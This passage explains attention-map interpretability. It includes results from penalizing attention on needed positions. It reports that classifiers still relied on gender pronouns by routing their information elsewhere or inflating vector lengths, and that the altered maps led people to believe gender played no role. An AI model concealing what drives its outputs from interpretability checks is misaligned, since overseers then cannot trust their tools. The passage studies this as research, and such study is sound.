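Here $F$ is the set of forbidden positions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For copying and reversal, they forbade the very position the network needed, so the penalty punished it for learning the diagonal. For English-to-German translation, they forbade the source words that matched the next output word. The networks had recurrent encoders and decoders, and the results are averages over five runs:

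| Network | Copying: accuracy | Copying: weight on correct position | Reversal: accuracy | Reversal: weight on correct position | Translation: BLEU | Translation: weight on matching words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 99.9% | 98.8% | 100% | 94.1% | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Weak penalty | 100% | 27.3% | 100% | 27.6% | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Strong penalty | 92.9% | 0.02% | 99.8% | 0.01% | 20.6 | 1.1% |
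| Uniform attention | 93.8% | 5.2% | 88.1% | 4.7% | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| No attention | 84.1% | 0% | 84.1% | 0% | 14.9 | 0% |

(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human reference translations.)

A network can therefore reverse a list almost perfectly while putting very little attention on the position of the item it is writing. In some of these networks, the line of high attention weights had shifted by one or two positions, so the encoder was probably passing each item to a nearby position. In others, all the attention was on the first hidden state, much as the 128-unit recall network kept attending to the last word. The random starting values affected which method a network learned.

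The classifiers got around the penalty in two ways. One task was to identify a person's gender from a biography. Without the pronouns, accuracy was at most 73%. After training the classifiers with the penalty, the team set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent network still got more than 99% right, because its encoder had already spread the pronouns' information to other words. A network without an encoder fell to about 50%. It had made the pronouns' vectors longer, so that even a tiny attention weight made a large contribution. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the vectors should reveal the second method but not the first.

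Pruthi and colleagues also showed that the altered maps can mislead people. Three participants were shown predictions from classifiers that partly used gender to predict a person's medical occupation, with words highlighted according to the classifiers' attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention and none with the altered attention.

These networks solved the task in an unusual way only because the penalty rewarded it. Under ordinary training, without the penalty, copying produced a nearly perfect diagonal, while bracket matching produced many different maps. One likely reason is that each output in copying depends on one input item, so the network comes to attend to that item as it learns the pairings. In bracket matching, the network can get information about the open bracket from cancellation across the whole string, so it doesn't need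 to attend to a particular position. A clean diagonal is therefore stronger evidence about how a copying network works than a diffuse map is about how a bracket-matching network fails.

### Explaining the score and the effect

An attention weight doesn't show why the head chose a position or what it took from there. The QK and OV tables of the sorting networks answer these questions for single tokens. In deeper networks, the hidden state at one position combines many kinds of information, so a table of tokens is no longer enough. One can instead write each hidden state as a sum of features, directions that stand for properties of the text, and expand the score into pairs:

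$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_{f}\sum_{g}x_{i,f}\,y_{j,g}\,B_{f,g}$$

Here $x_{i,f}$ is the strength of feature $f$ at the attending position, $y_{j,g}$ is the strength of feature $g$ at the source position, and $B_{f,g}$ is how strongly the head matches those two features. Aitken and colleagues' nine products are a small version of this expansion, with position, word and remainder as the features. Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing attention through feature interactions applies the same approach to language models.

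In the "a b c a b" example, the induction head's heat map shows a large weight on c at the second b. The expansion can show that the score comes mainly from the pair "current token is b" and "preceded by b". If this pair adds 3 to the score of c and all five positions would otherwise score 0, the weight on c is $e^3/(e^3+4)\approx0.83$, compared with 0.20 without the pair. If the head instead preferred positions two places back, the map would look the same on this text, but the head would attend to the wrong token on other texts.

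A similar expansion of the value vectors shows which features the head adds at its destination, and whether it promotes or suppresses them. The length of a value vector can't distinguish a copying head from a suppressing one, because both may add equally large vectors. The expansion could also help explain heads that matter for induction but fail a screen for the induction pattern.

If the features leave out part of the hidden state, the explanation may miss much of the score. Softmax also normalizes scores across positions, so a position can gain weight because the scores of other positions fell, even if its own score stayed the same. Explaining a change between two checkpoints therefore requires expanding the scores of those other positions as well. Removing the supposed feature pair and running the network again would then test whether the head depends on it.
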